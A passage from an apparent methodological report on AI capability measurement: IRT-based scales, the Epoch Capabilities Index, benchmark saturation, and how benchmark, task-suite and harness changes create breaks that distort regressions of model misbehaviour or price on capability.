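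The shape of the curve near the top is an assumption too. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops abruptly at 0% and 100%, and it fitted as well as the S-curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864). If the two are equally steep at 50% and the S-curve has a discrimination of 1, a rise from 90% to 99% takes 2.4 units of capability on the S-curve but only 0.36 on the straight line. The data don't show which is closer to the truth, so the distance between two nearly saturated models on one benchmark depends heavily on the formula.

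### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of this work and now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It uses the same S-curve with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and discrimination. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's range and a 90% interval. The fit does not use release date, developer or training compute, so an analyst can add those variables to a risk regression without having already built them into the capability covariate.

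The current version treats scores as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation around it is

2 × s × √(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. Epoch AI estimates s separately for each benchmark, starting from a prior guess centred near 0.1. A noise of 0.1 is as large as the sampling error of a test with only 25 questions, because it also covers differences in test conditions and each model's particular strengths. Noise of that size would raise the standard error in the hand-worked link from 0.25 to 0.7, and from 0.7 to about 2 with the nearly saturated bridging models.

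Replacing least squares with a beta distribution gives scores near the ceiling more influence. The table shows how much information a score carries about a model's capability, relative to a score of 50% on the same benchmark, when s is 0.1.

| Expected score | Least squares | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 88% | 18% | 48% |
| 95% | 4% | 27% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 17% |

The extra influence helps if the difference between 95% and 99% reflects skill, but it does harm if faulty questions cap scores at 95%, because neither version of the formula has a parameter for a ceiling below 100%. A model held at 95% by faulty questions will look as if it had reached the limit of its ability, and the fit will underestimate its capability. The fit can also overestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

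Epoch AI clips scores to between 0.001 and 0.999. The exact cap matters less because the beta distribution allows for noise. If we read the index value for a perfect score directly off the ARC-AGI curve, raising the cap from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds eleven points. With the beta distribution and s at 0.1, the same change raises the best-fitting index value by only about two points, from 167 to 169.

The index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scores above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks gets no index value, however many tests it has taken. This rule keeps the published values from depending on ceilings alone, but it turns capped observations into missing ones. In a risk regression, this has the same effect as dropping the capped models.

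Finally, Epoch AI shifts and stretches every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two models therefore have no uncertainty on the published scale, although their true capabilities are no better known than before. Their uncertainty moves to the other models, whose intervals measure distance from this pair, and it grows with that distance. If the data overstate the gap between the two by 10%, a model that belongs at 170 will appear at about 166. The same error moves all the frontier models together, so an analyst who treats the published intervals as independent errors will miss it.

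### Is the index "saturation-proof"?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof" because it allows comparisons even as individual benchmarks saturate. This is true as long as harder benchmarks exist and share enough models with the older ones, but not if the whole collection saturates. Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum value, but it still needs tests that can place a model on the scale. If new benchmarks stopped appearing, the best models would score above 90% on nearly all of the existing ones and drop out of the index under the four-score rule.

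*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same limit for a scale built on a fixed set of anchor questions. When a model falls outside the range of the models used for calibration, too few questions are near its level to place it on the scale. The paper proposes generating new questions near the model's limit as needed and attaching them to the existing scale. This could extend the scale without a new benchmark, but it still requires some model that answers the new questions correctly sometimes but not always.

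A hard new benchmark has the same problem at first, because most models score close to 0% on it, where the curve is as flat as it is at the ceiling. A score near zero is compatible with almost any high difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high for this reason.

Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty can flatten the risk slope. In the hand-worked link, suppose the analyst sets B's difficulty at 6 instead of 5. The model that scores 73.1% on B then appears at 7 on the capability scale instead of 6. If the true slope is 0.3 per unit, the log-odds of misbehaviour are 0.9 higher for this model than for the older models, whose capability averages 3. The analyst divides that 0.9 by four units instead of three and gets a slope of 0.225. In a joint fit, the model's scores on other benchmarks limit the error, but less so when most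 of those scores are near the ceiling.

### Benchmark averages and single questions

Educational testers fit IRT to individual answers, whereas Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI fit it to the average score on each benchmark. Averages are available for far more benchmarks, but the fit then depends on how the questions are grouped. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their fit, whereas question-level IRT counts each answer once however the analyst groups the questions. If a collection contains many similar benchmarks, an index built on averages can therefore tilt towards whatever those benchmarks have in common.

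A model's answers to individual questions also contain information that its average score hides. *Position* (2025) notes that under item response theory (IRT), two models with the same accuracy can get different capability estimates if the questions they fail differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate stronger from weaker models. Analyzing individual answers can therefore provide more information about capability from a nearly saturated benchmark.

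*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates capability only from questions that are still hard. It first fits IRT to all models and questions in a domain. For each half-year, it then sets aside every question that the three most capable models from the previous half-year all answered correctly. Finally, it re-estimates the capabilities of the old and new models from the remaining questions, keeping the question parameters at their original values so that every half-year shares one scale.

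Selecting questions this way can make newer models look more capable than they are. Suppose each of the three older models has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The method keeps the 27% of questions that at least one of them got wrong, and each older model's accuracy on those is only 63%. An equally capable new model would still average 90% on them. With a discrimination of 1, it would appear about 1.7 units stronger. Choosing the questions with a separate set of models would remove this bias.

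Faulty questions also make linking harder, because they are the last to remain unsolved. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in most of them. An analyst who keeps only the unsolved questions from an old benchmark, without checking them, may end up measuring how models respond to errors in the benchmark.

### Whether one number is enough

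All these scales assume that a single number describes a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives the main evidence for this. Across 17 benchmarks, the median pairwise rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so a model that does well on mathematics tends to do well on coding too.

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, if benchmarks measure a capability, tests of the same capability should correlate strongly with one another (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of other things (discriminant validity). In Epoch AI's figures, benchmarks correlate well overall, but only slightly better within categories than across them, which fits a dominant general factor better than several distinct skills.

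Benchmark scores can correlate strongly across all models but weakly among frontier models. A sample that ranges from weak to strong models produces high correlations because the strong ones are better at nearly everything. If an analyst keeps only models that cover half the original spread in capability, a correlation of 0.73 would typically fall to about 0.47. A single capability score is therefore least reliable for distinguishing frontier models, where its accuracy matters most for a risk regression.

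Ho and colleagues found signs in their fit's prediction errors that some models are specialised. The fit predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which a second dimension separated models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. If the risk in question depends on coding skill, a regression on the general index will understate these models' relevant capability and may attribute the extra risk from their coding skill to their developer.

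Epoch AI offers narrower indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security, and one of these may suit a particular risk better than the general index. The mathematics and software engineering indices use a subset of the general index's benchmarks, so a single saturated benchmark affects them more.

A four-axis extension of the index separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks carried out by agents, and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores much better than a one-axis version, but the scores fill only about 6% of the table of models and benchmarks. Without extra assumptions, such as that successive releases in a model family tend to improve, repeated runs of the fit settled on different sets of axes. A risk regression on all four axes would also need five coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from the 12 to 40 models in a typical comparison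 of misbehaviour.

Saturation also directly affects the question-answering axis. The eight benchmarks that best define it were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90%. No frontier model has a score on any of these benchmarks, so their positions on the axis come from the assumptions about model families. Running the old benchmarks on a few current models would give the old and new benchmarks some models in common, though most of the new scores would be close to the ceiling.

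## Jumps in the scale when a saturated benchmark is replaced

A capability series that covers several generations of models usually contains breaks, which are dates when the numbers jump even though no model has changed. Breaks occur when testers move to a new benchmark, revise the tasks or scoring of an old one, re-estimate an index, or change the harness that connects the model to the test. In a risk regression, a break can look like a change in how dangerous models are at a given level of capability.

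### Raw scores from two tests in one column

Treating a new benchmark's scores as a continuation of the old one's causes the crudest break in the scale. A model that scores 95% on the old test and 12% on its successor appears to drop by about five logits. GPT-5 mini would appear to lose 2.7 logits if FrontierMath replaced OTIS Mock AIME.

Suppose eight models have true capabilities X of 0 to 7, and their log-odds of misbehaviour are exactly −5 + 0.3X. Testers run the four least capable models on the old benchmark and the other four on a new benchmark that is five units harder. The analyst records the logit of each score without putting the two tests on a common scale.

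| True capability | Benchmark | Recorded capability | Log-odds of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | old | 0 | −5.0 |
| 1 | old | 1 | −4.7 |
| 2 | old | 2 | −4.4 |
| 3 | old | 3 | −4.1 |
| 4 | new | −1 | −3.8 |
| 5 | new | 0 | −3.5 |
| 6 | new | 1 | −3.2 |
| 7 | new | 2 | −2.9 |

The fitted risk slope drops from 0.30 to 0.05, so capability appears almost unrelated to risk. The newer models have 4.5 times the odds of misbehaving compared with older models at the same recorded capability. An analyst could easily mistake this for a sudden decline in safety.

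If a break raises recorded capability by s units and the risk slope is b, the log-odds of misbehaviour at a given recorded capability change by −b × s. Here b is 0.3 and s is −5, so the log-odds rise by 1.5. If s is positive instead, new models look more capable than they are, and therefore safer for their capability.

### What a period indicator can't separate

A common fix is to add a period indicator, a variable that equals 1 for models tested after the change and 0 for the rest. In the example, this restores the slope to 0.30, and the indicator's coefficient is 1.5, the full size of the break.

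But the indicator also absorbs any real change at the same date. Suppose developers introduced better safety training with the fifth model, which lowered the log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.5 from then on. The coefficient would be 1.0, but it would also be 1.0 if the training did nothing and the new test were only 3.3 units harder. The regression can't distinguish between the two cases.

Bridging models can separate the effect of the break from the effect of the training, because they provide a separate estimate of how much harder the new test is. If the estimated difference is five units, the break accounts for 1.5 of the log-odds, which leaves −0.5 for the training. Any error in the link carries over to this estimate, but a standard error of 0.25 units in the link contributes a standard error of only 0.075 to the training effect. With nearly saturated bridging models, the link's standard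 error could be 0.7 units, and the 95% interval for the training effect would run from about −0.9 to −0.1 even if everything else were known exactly.

A period indicator corrects only for a constant shift in scores. If the new test also stretches the scale, the analyst needs a separate risk slope for each period, and the difference between the slopes will reflect both the stretch and any real change in how risk depends on capability.

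### Revising the tasks: METR's Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the task suite it uses to estimate time horizons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could easily exploit them.

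METR published old and new estimates for seven models.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.2 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.6 |
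| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.1 |

The two oldest models moved down and the others moved up, so the revision stretched the scale. A line fitted to these seven models gives 1.26 new doublings for each old one. If risk rose by exactly 0.30 log-odds per doubling on the old values, the fitted slope on the new values would be 0.23, even though no model's behaviour had changed.

The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. This makes the growth rate about 25% higher, although METR describes it as 20% faster progress, which is about the reduction in the doubling time. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the suite therefore measures a slightly different quantity. It still considers the new suite better, partly because the estimates are more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper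 confidence limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the original series. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and others were too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend. An analyst who fills the gaps with old values mixes two scales. The distance from GPT-4 1106 to GPT-5 is 4.0 doublings on the old suite and 5.9 on the new one, but comparing GPT-4 1106's old value with GPT-5's new one gives 4.7.

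### Revising the fit: the correction of March 2026

METR's estimates changed again on 3 March 2026, this time with the same tasks. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve of a model's success rate against the logarithm of task length and finding where the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) explains in a 20 March post that the old procedure penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too flat.

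For a strong model, a flatter curve gives a longer horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, which is a log-odds of 1.39. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, its predicted success rate falls to 50% after 2.3 doublings, at about 20 hours. If they fall by 0.7, it reaches 50% at about 16 hours. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the horizon instead.

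The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about 0.3 doublings. This cut changes the predicted odds of misbehaviour by about 10% if the risk slope is 0.3 per doubling. That is small compared with the changes from the new task suite.

Estimates for the strongest model remain sensitive to such choices. METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the changed results were strictly better. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be much steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

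Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons generally moved by 5–10%. The drop came almost entirely from removing five AI research tasks, taken from the benchmark RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. A future change to the suite could therefore move the best model much more than the rest, and applying the same shift or rescaling to every model's horizon would not correct for that.

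### Re-estimating an index

A composite index can change even when nobody reruns a test. On Epoch AI's index, new scores can change the estimated difficulty of an old benchmark, and therefore the estimated capability of every model tested on it.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.3, and a later Epoch AI table puts it at 142.7. With a risk slope of 0.05 per index point, this small revision changes the predicted odds of misbehaviour by 2%. Larger revisions are more likely for models with few benchmark scores. When Ho and colleagues required fewer benchmarks per model, they found more models with unexpectedly high or low capability estimates. New models often have few scores at first, so their index values are probably the least settled.

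Each edition of the index estimates all its models together, so an analyst can easily avoid this kind of break by taking every value from the same edition and recording that edition's date. METR's series is harder to keep consistent because METR can't rerun models that are no longer available.

### Changing the harness

On the same day, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra that are 6.4 logits apart: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

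The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% comes from the maximum setting and the 99.9% from a lower one. ARC Prize reports scores for every setting, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 3.7 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 3.7 |
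| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 6.7 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 4.6 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.4 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 4.0 |

At maximum effort, the harness accounts for 3.7 logits of the headline gap. The other 2.7 logits come from the difference between 98.6% and 99.9%, only 1.3 percentage points. That part is hard to interpret because scores this close to the ceiling are a poor measure of capability.

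The harness difference produced a false jump in press coverage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the media, including TNW in its own launch coverage, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Those scores are 9.4 logits apart, but the gap is only 3.0 logits when both models use the standard harness. With a risk slope of 0.3 per logit, Astra's predicted odds of misbehaving are 17 times Sol's using the first gap and 2.5 times using the second. If the measured ratio were 2.5, an analyst using the first gap would wrongly conclude that Astra was remarkably safe for its capability.

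Subtracting a fixed amount for the harness probably wouldn't work either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that also retained reasoning and condensed conversations. If the tripling applied to Sol, its score would have risen from 7.8% to about 23%, a gain of 1.3 logits. Astra gained 3.7 logits at maximum effort, so Astra may make much better use of these features.

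The better harness for a risk estimate is the one that more closely matches how people will use the model. The standard harness is fairer for comparing developers, but it may understate what a model can do in a product that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize now plans to report both results with labels, so an analyst can build a consistent series from either.

### When the successor tests something else

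Linking assumes that the old and new tests measure the same ability. GPQA consists of science questions, whereas SWE-bench Verified requires a model to repair software as an agent. In scores compiled by Amin, o1 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet 78% to 68% on GPQA but trails it 41% to 62% on SWE-bench Verified. Rescaling can stretch or shift scores but can't reverse the order of two models, so no conversion from one test to the other fits both models.

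Amin fitted a line that predicts GPQA scores from SWE-bench scores across 34 models. The correlation is 0.72, but the 95% prediction interval extends 16 percentage points in each direction. On average, Google's models score 5.5 points higher on GPQA than the line predicts, and Anthropic's score 6.9 points lower. Each average covers a few models, and most of the scores come from the developers.

If risk rises with capability, replacing GPQA with SWE-bench Verified would make Anthropic's models look safer for their capability and Google's look riskier, because Anthropic's models would move up the capability scale relative to Google's. A period indicator wouldn't correct this because the two developers' models move in opposite directions. Starting a second series and fitting a separate regression is better. The two risk slopes may then differ, since they describe how risk varies with two different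 abilities.

Time horizons may face the same problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member doubts that METR's capability team can create software tasks from a similar distribution that are hard enough for new models. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that depend more on judgement. In one of them, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Mixing such tasks into the main series could make progress appear to slow simply because the test had changed.

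Data from real work might produce an even larger break. Naam writes that from June to October 2026, the length of real internal tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If an analyst switched from benchmark horizons to such data, capability growth would seem to slow sharply, and any continued rise in misbehaviour would seem to happen at nearly constant capability.

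### A replacement that failed too

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious flaws in about 30% of its public tasks. An analyst who followed the recommendation to avoid the ceiling that faulty tasks put on scores would have broken the data series and switched to a test whose ceiling may be lower.

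If models could solve none of the flawed tasks, the ceiling on SWE-bench Pro would be about 70%. As on SWE-bench Verified, this would compress the differences between strong models' scores. A link based on weaker models would not account for this compression, so it would underestimate the strongest models' capability.

Repairing the benchmark would cause another break in the scale. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks would score 63% before the repair and 90% after it, a jump of 1.7 logits with no change in ability. In a risk regression, models tested after the repair would look safer than models with the same score tested before it. The tester can prevent this by rescoring old models on the remaining tasks, which requires only their stored results for each task.

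Amin proposes a rule for when to change benchmarks. It divides the spread of the five best scores on the old test by the spread on the new one, and recommends changing when the ratio falls below 0.2. For SWE-bench Verified and GPQA, the ratio is 1.3/9.1, or 0.14. The rule is a convenient warning, but it comes late for linking the two scales, because the top models are already nearly tied on the old test by then. It also doesn't measure whether the new test is sound. Faulty tasks that some models happen to pass can widen the spread on the new test and make a bad replacement look good.

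### Overlapping the old and new tests

To measure a break in the scale, testers need to run the same models on both tests before they retire the old one. The time available depends on how much harder the new test is. Suppose both tests are as steep as ARC-AGI and the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Frontier models will then score between 5% and 95% on both tests for about 16 months if the new one is two logits harder, but for less than four months if it is five logits harder.

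Testers can extend the overlap by including small new models, which are less capable than frontier models released at the same time. They also need to test older models before developers withdraw them. METR ran GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview on its new tasks while both models were still available, although it had not yet moved to its new testing software.

When several parts of a test change at once, testers can vary each part separately. When METR introduced the new tasks, it also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It ran three models on both sets of tasks in both kinds of software. The estimated horizons for o3 were as follows.

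| Software | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. Switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Most of o3's revision therefore seems to come from the tasks. METR reaches the same conclusion for the series as a whole, apart from random variation between runs. The software still mattered for some models, as both o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks.

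### Checking a jump against other measures

An analyst can refit the risk regression on two frozen editions of the capability data, using the same models and misbehaviour results, so that any change in the slope comes from the revision. If newer models look unusually risky in only one edition, that finding may be an artefact. METR makes this check possible by dating its updates and keeping the original estimates available alongside the current ones. The original series ends in November 2025, so it can't be used to check later models.

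A jump may also come from imprecise measurement rather than a revision. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, almost four doublings, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

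Researchers can also check whether the same jump appears in a measure that was not revised at that date. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale accelerated in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year, or 1.95 times the earlier pace. They compare this with METR's finding that the doubling time of horizons may have shortened from seven to four months in 2024, a 1.75-fold acceleration. On METR's original and revised suites, horizons have doubled every 109 and 89 days respectively since 2024, faster than over the whole period in both cases. A revision to one series is therefore unlikely to explain the acceleration, though it does affect the estimate of its size.

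### Testing for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues also used artificial data to test whether their scale can reveal a change in how fast capability grows. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily until a certain date and faster afterwards, while benchmarks continued to get harder at the old rate. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They estimated capability from the remaining scores and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend.

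When the pace doubled for all models, the test detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The test also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose one period in ten contains a real doubling of the pace and the test catches 90% of these. With a false-positive rate of 38%, only about one alarm in five would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

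The false-positive rate could be higher in practice, because the artificial data contained no revised tasks or changes of harness. The method also assumes that the pace changes on a single date, and Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations may be more gradual. Requiring an alarm from two independent measures would cut the average false-positive rate to about 14%. But indices that share benchmarks aren't independent, so revising a shared benchmark could set off both alarms.

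## How the choice of linking benchmarks changes the risk slope

Two capability scales can rank models identically but space them differently. A regression uses the distances between models, so the two scales can give different risk slopes. An analyst who puts old and new benchmarks on one scale therefore influences the slope by choosing which benchmarks link them.

Suppose three models have misbehaviour log-odds of −5, −4 and −3, and two sets of linking benchmarks place them as follows.

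| Model | Log-odds of misbehaviour | Capability, first scale | Capability, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −3 | 2 | 3 |

The fitted slope is 1.0 on the first scale and 0.64 on the second, even though the rank correlation between the scales is 1 and the ordinary correlation, which takes distances into account, is 0.98.

Most of this drop comes from the change of unit. If the analyst shrinks the second scale until A and C are again two units apart, the slope is 0.96. But the uneven spacing also affects forecasts, which don't depend on the unit. Suppose a fourth model ranks next on both scales, at 3 on the first and 6 on the second. The line for the first scale predicts a misbehavior rate of 11.9%, and the line for the second predicts 26.9%.

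The spacing of models on the capability scale can even determine the sign of the slope. If misbehaviour rises at every step up the ranking, the slope is positive on any scale that keeps the order, but real data rarely follow this pattern. With log-odds of −4, −3 and −4.2, the slope is −0.10 if the models lie at 0, 1 and 2, but +0.21 if they lie at 0, 1 and 1.2. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) makes a similar point about survey scales used as the outcome, where the sign, significance and relative size of a coefficient can all depend on how the analyst spaces the answers. Since published relations between capability and misbehaviour are mostly weak, their signs may also depend on how the models are spaced.

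Education researchers have seen such reversals in practice. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) rescaled reading scores from two American surveys without changing the children's rank order. In one survey, plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap over the first school years, and in the other they greatly reduced it. According to Brookings (2016), scores from different item response models usually correlate very highly but can differ considerably for extremely weak or strong students, and frontier models are in the same position as the strongest students.

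### A scale held together by ten anchors

The closest measured case in AI has price as its outcome, not risk. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, wanted to know how fast the price of AI falls after adjusting for quality, and fitted

log(price) = intercept + β × capability + month effect

Here β is the change in log price per unit of capability, so it corresponds to the risk slope. Zhu estimated capability from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks, using an S-shaped curve with an error term:

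logit(score) = α(C − D) + error

The error has the same spread for every benchmark and at every level of capability.

Ten benchmarks serve as anchors. To qualify, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from models released on each side of 1 July 2024, and a standard deviation of at least 0.10 among the later models' scores. The first condition ensures that an anchor connects the two periods. The second excludes benchmarks too saturated to separate recent models.

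| Anchor | What it tests | Earlier scores | Later scores | Spread of later scores | Zhu's release-year test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 38 | 217 | 0.16 | flagged |
| MMLU | broad knowledge | 177 | 38 | 0.12 | flagged |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 146 | 16 | 0.18 | flagged |
| WinoGrande | common sense | 126 | 11 | 0.11 | flagged |
| ARC AI2 | school science (unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 123 | 10 | 0.22 | flagged |
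| HellaSwag | common sense | 97 | 10 | 0.13 | flagged |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 34 | 74 | 0.23 | passed |
| OTIS Mock AIME | competition mathematics | 21 | 209 | 0.30 | passed |
| WeirdML | machine-learning tasks | 10 | 151 | 0.19 | passed |
| METR time horizons | long software tasks | 11 | 38 | 0.12 | too few models |

Zhu fitted the scale in two stages. The first used only the anchors, which cover 480 of the models, with GPQA Diamond's difficulty fixed at 0 and its discrimination at 1. The second held the anchors' parameters fixed and estimated the parameters of the other 54 benchmarks and the capabilities of all the models. This keeps new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the part of the scale that connects the generations, but any fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

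Five anchors barely met the minimum of ten scores. When Zhu raised the minimum to 20, only GPQA Diamond, MMLU, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME still qualified, but the estimated annual fall in price changed little, from 0.50 to 0.48 log points. The choice of anchors therefore seems to matter more than their number.

### Benchmarks that behave differently for newer models

A benchmark shows differential functioning if equally capable models from different groups tend to get different scores on it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, reports that 48 closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and 33 open-weight models passed 50.7%. The closed models may simply be better at refusing harmful requests, so this gap alone doesn't show differential functioning. To test for it, the audit first matches models on estimated refusal ability, then checks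 whether the groups still differ on particular items.

Differential functioning is common in tests of language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares questions in English with the same questions in other languages. On average, 48.3% of the tested questions in MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, functioned differently from their English versions, compared with 31.8% in MMLU.

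Zhu's groups are release cohorts, because newer models may have trained on the test questions. The test adds a term to the curve,

logit(score) = α(C − D − γ × cohort) + error

where cohort is 1 for one group of models and 0 for the other, and γ is the extra difficulty the benchmark has for the first group. A γ clearly different from zero means that capability alone doesn't explain the scores. Zhu also allowed each benchmark's curve to bend near the ceiling, since compressed scores can otherwise look like a cohort difference. They can also hide one. In a comparison of models released before and after OTIS Mock AIME, the difference became significant only after this adjustment.

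Zhu had planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, which would match the suspected cause. But seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly all the models, so they have no usable comparison group. Comparing models by release year was possible for nine anchors, and the six that showed a significant difference became the exclusion list.

The exclusion list depends on how Zhu grouped the models. The planned comparison worked for WeirdML, METR's time horizons and OTIS Mock AIME and flagged all three, but none is on the list. MATH Level 5 is the only anchor that neither comparison flagged. By Zhu's measure, MATH Level 5 has been saturated since May 2025, meaning at least half of the frontier models score within five points of 100%.

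The test flagged all five anchors whose scores come mostly from the models' developers, but only one (GPQA Diamond) of the four testable anchors with mostly independent scores. It may therefore be detecting a difference in how developers ran the older benchmarks, so the flags don't prove that models trained on the questions.

### The slope without the six anchors

When Zhu removed the six flagged anchors and rebuilt the scale, the order of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998 across the 496 models on both scales), but the median slope of log price on capability fell from 1.00 to 0.48. Both slopes are per standard deviation of capability, so a change of unit doesn't explain the drop.

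The size of the drop depends on how the regression handles errors in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of capability | Slope with all ten anchors | Slope without the flagged six | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates used as if exact | 1.00 | 0.48 | −52% |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.43 | −48% |
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.42 | −25% |

Regression calibration replaces each estimate with the expected true value, given its standard error. The plausible-values method is multiple imputation with 20 draws per model. Zhu makes these draws without using price, which tends to flatten the slope and may be why the anchors appear to matter less in the last row.

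The annual fall in quality-adjusted prices also changed. When the estimates are treated as exact, prices fell by 0.89 log points a year (95% interval 0.59 to 1.19), or 59%, with all ten anchors, and by 0.38 log points a year (0.04 to 0.72), or 32%, without the six.

Zhu explains the change by the age of the excluded benchmarks, which carry much of the scale's spread between generations. Suppose three older models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, three newer ones have 3, 4 and 5, and the outcome rises by 0.5 per unit. If the old anchors overstate the gap between generations by two units, the newer models appear at 5, 6 and 7. The order is unchanged, but the effect on the slope depends on the regression:

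- If the regression compares models only within a generation, the slope is still 0.5 per unit. The standard deviation across all six models rises from 1.7 to 2.6, so the slope per standard deviation rises from 0.85 to 1.3.
- If it compares all six models directly, the slope per unit falls from 0.5 to 0.32.

Zhu's month effects restrict that regression to comparing models on sale in the same month, which makes it somewhat like the first case. Removing anchors that exaggerate the gap would then lower the slope per standard deviation, as Zhu found. In a risk regression without a time term, removing the same anchors could raise the slope per unit.

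The lower slope isn't necessarily more accurate. The six excluded benchmarks supply 707 of the 783 anchor scores from models released before July 2024, so the rebuilt scale connects the generations through only 76 early scores. The exclusion also removes all the tests of knowledge and common sense, leaving anchors that measure only mathematics, machine learning and long software tasks. Price may be less closely related to those abilities.

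### Smaller errors at the frontier

The median standard error of the capability estimates was 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 in the most capable fifth. Zhu had expected saturation to make the estimates least precise for the strongest models.

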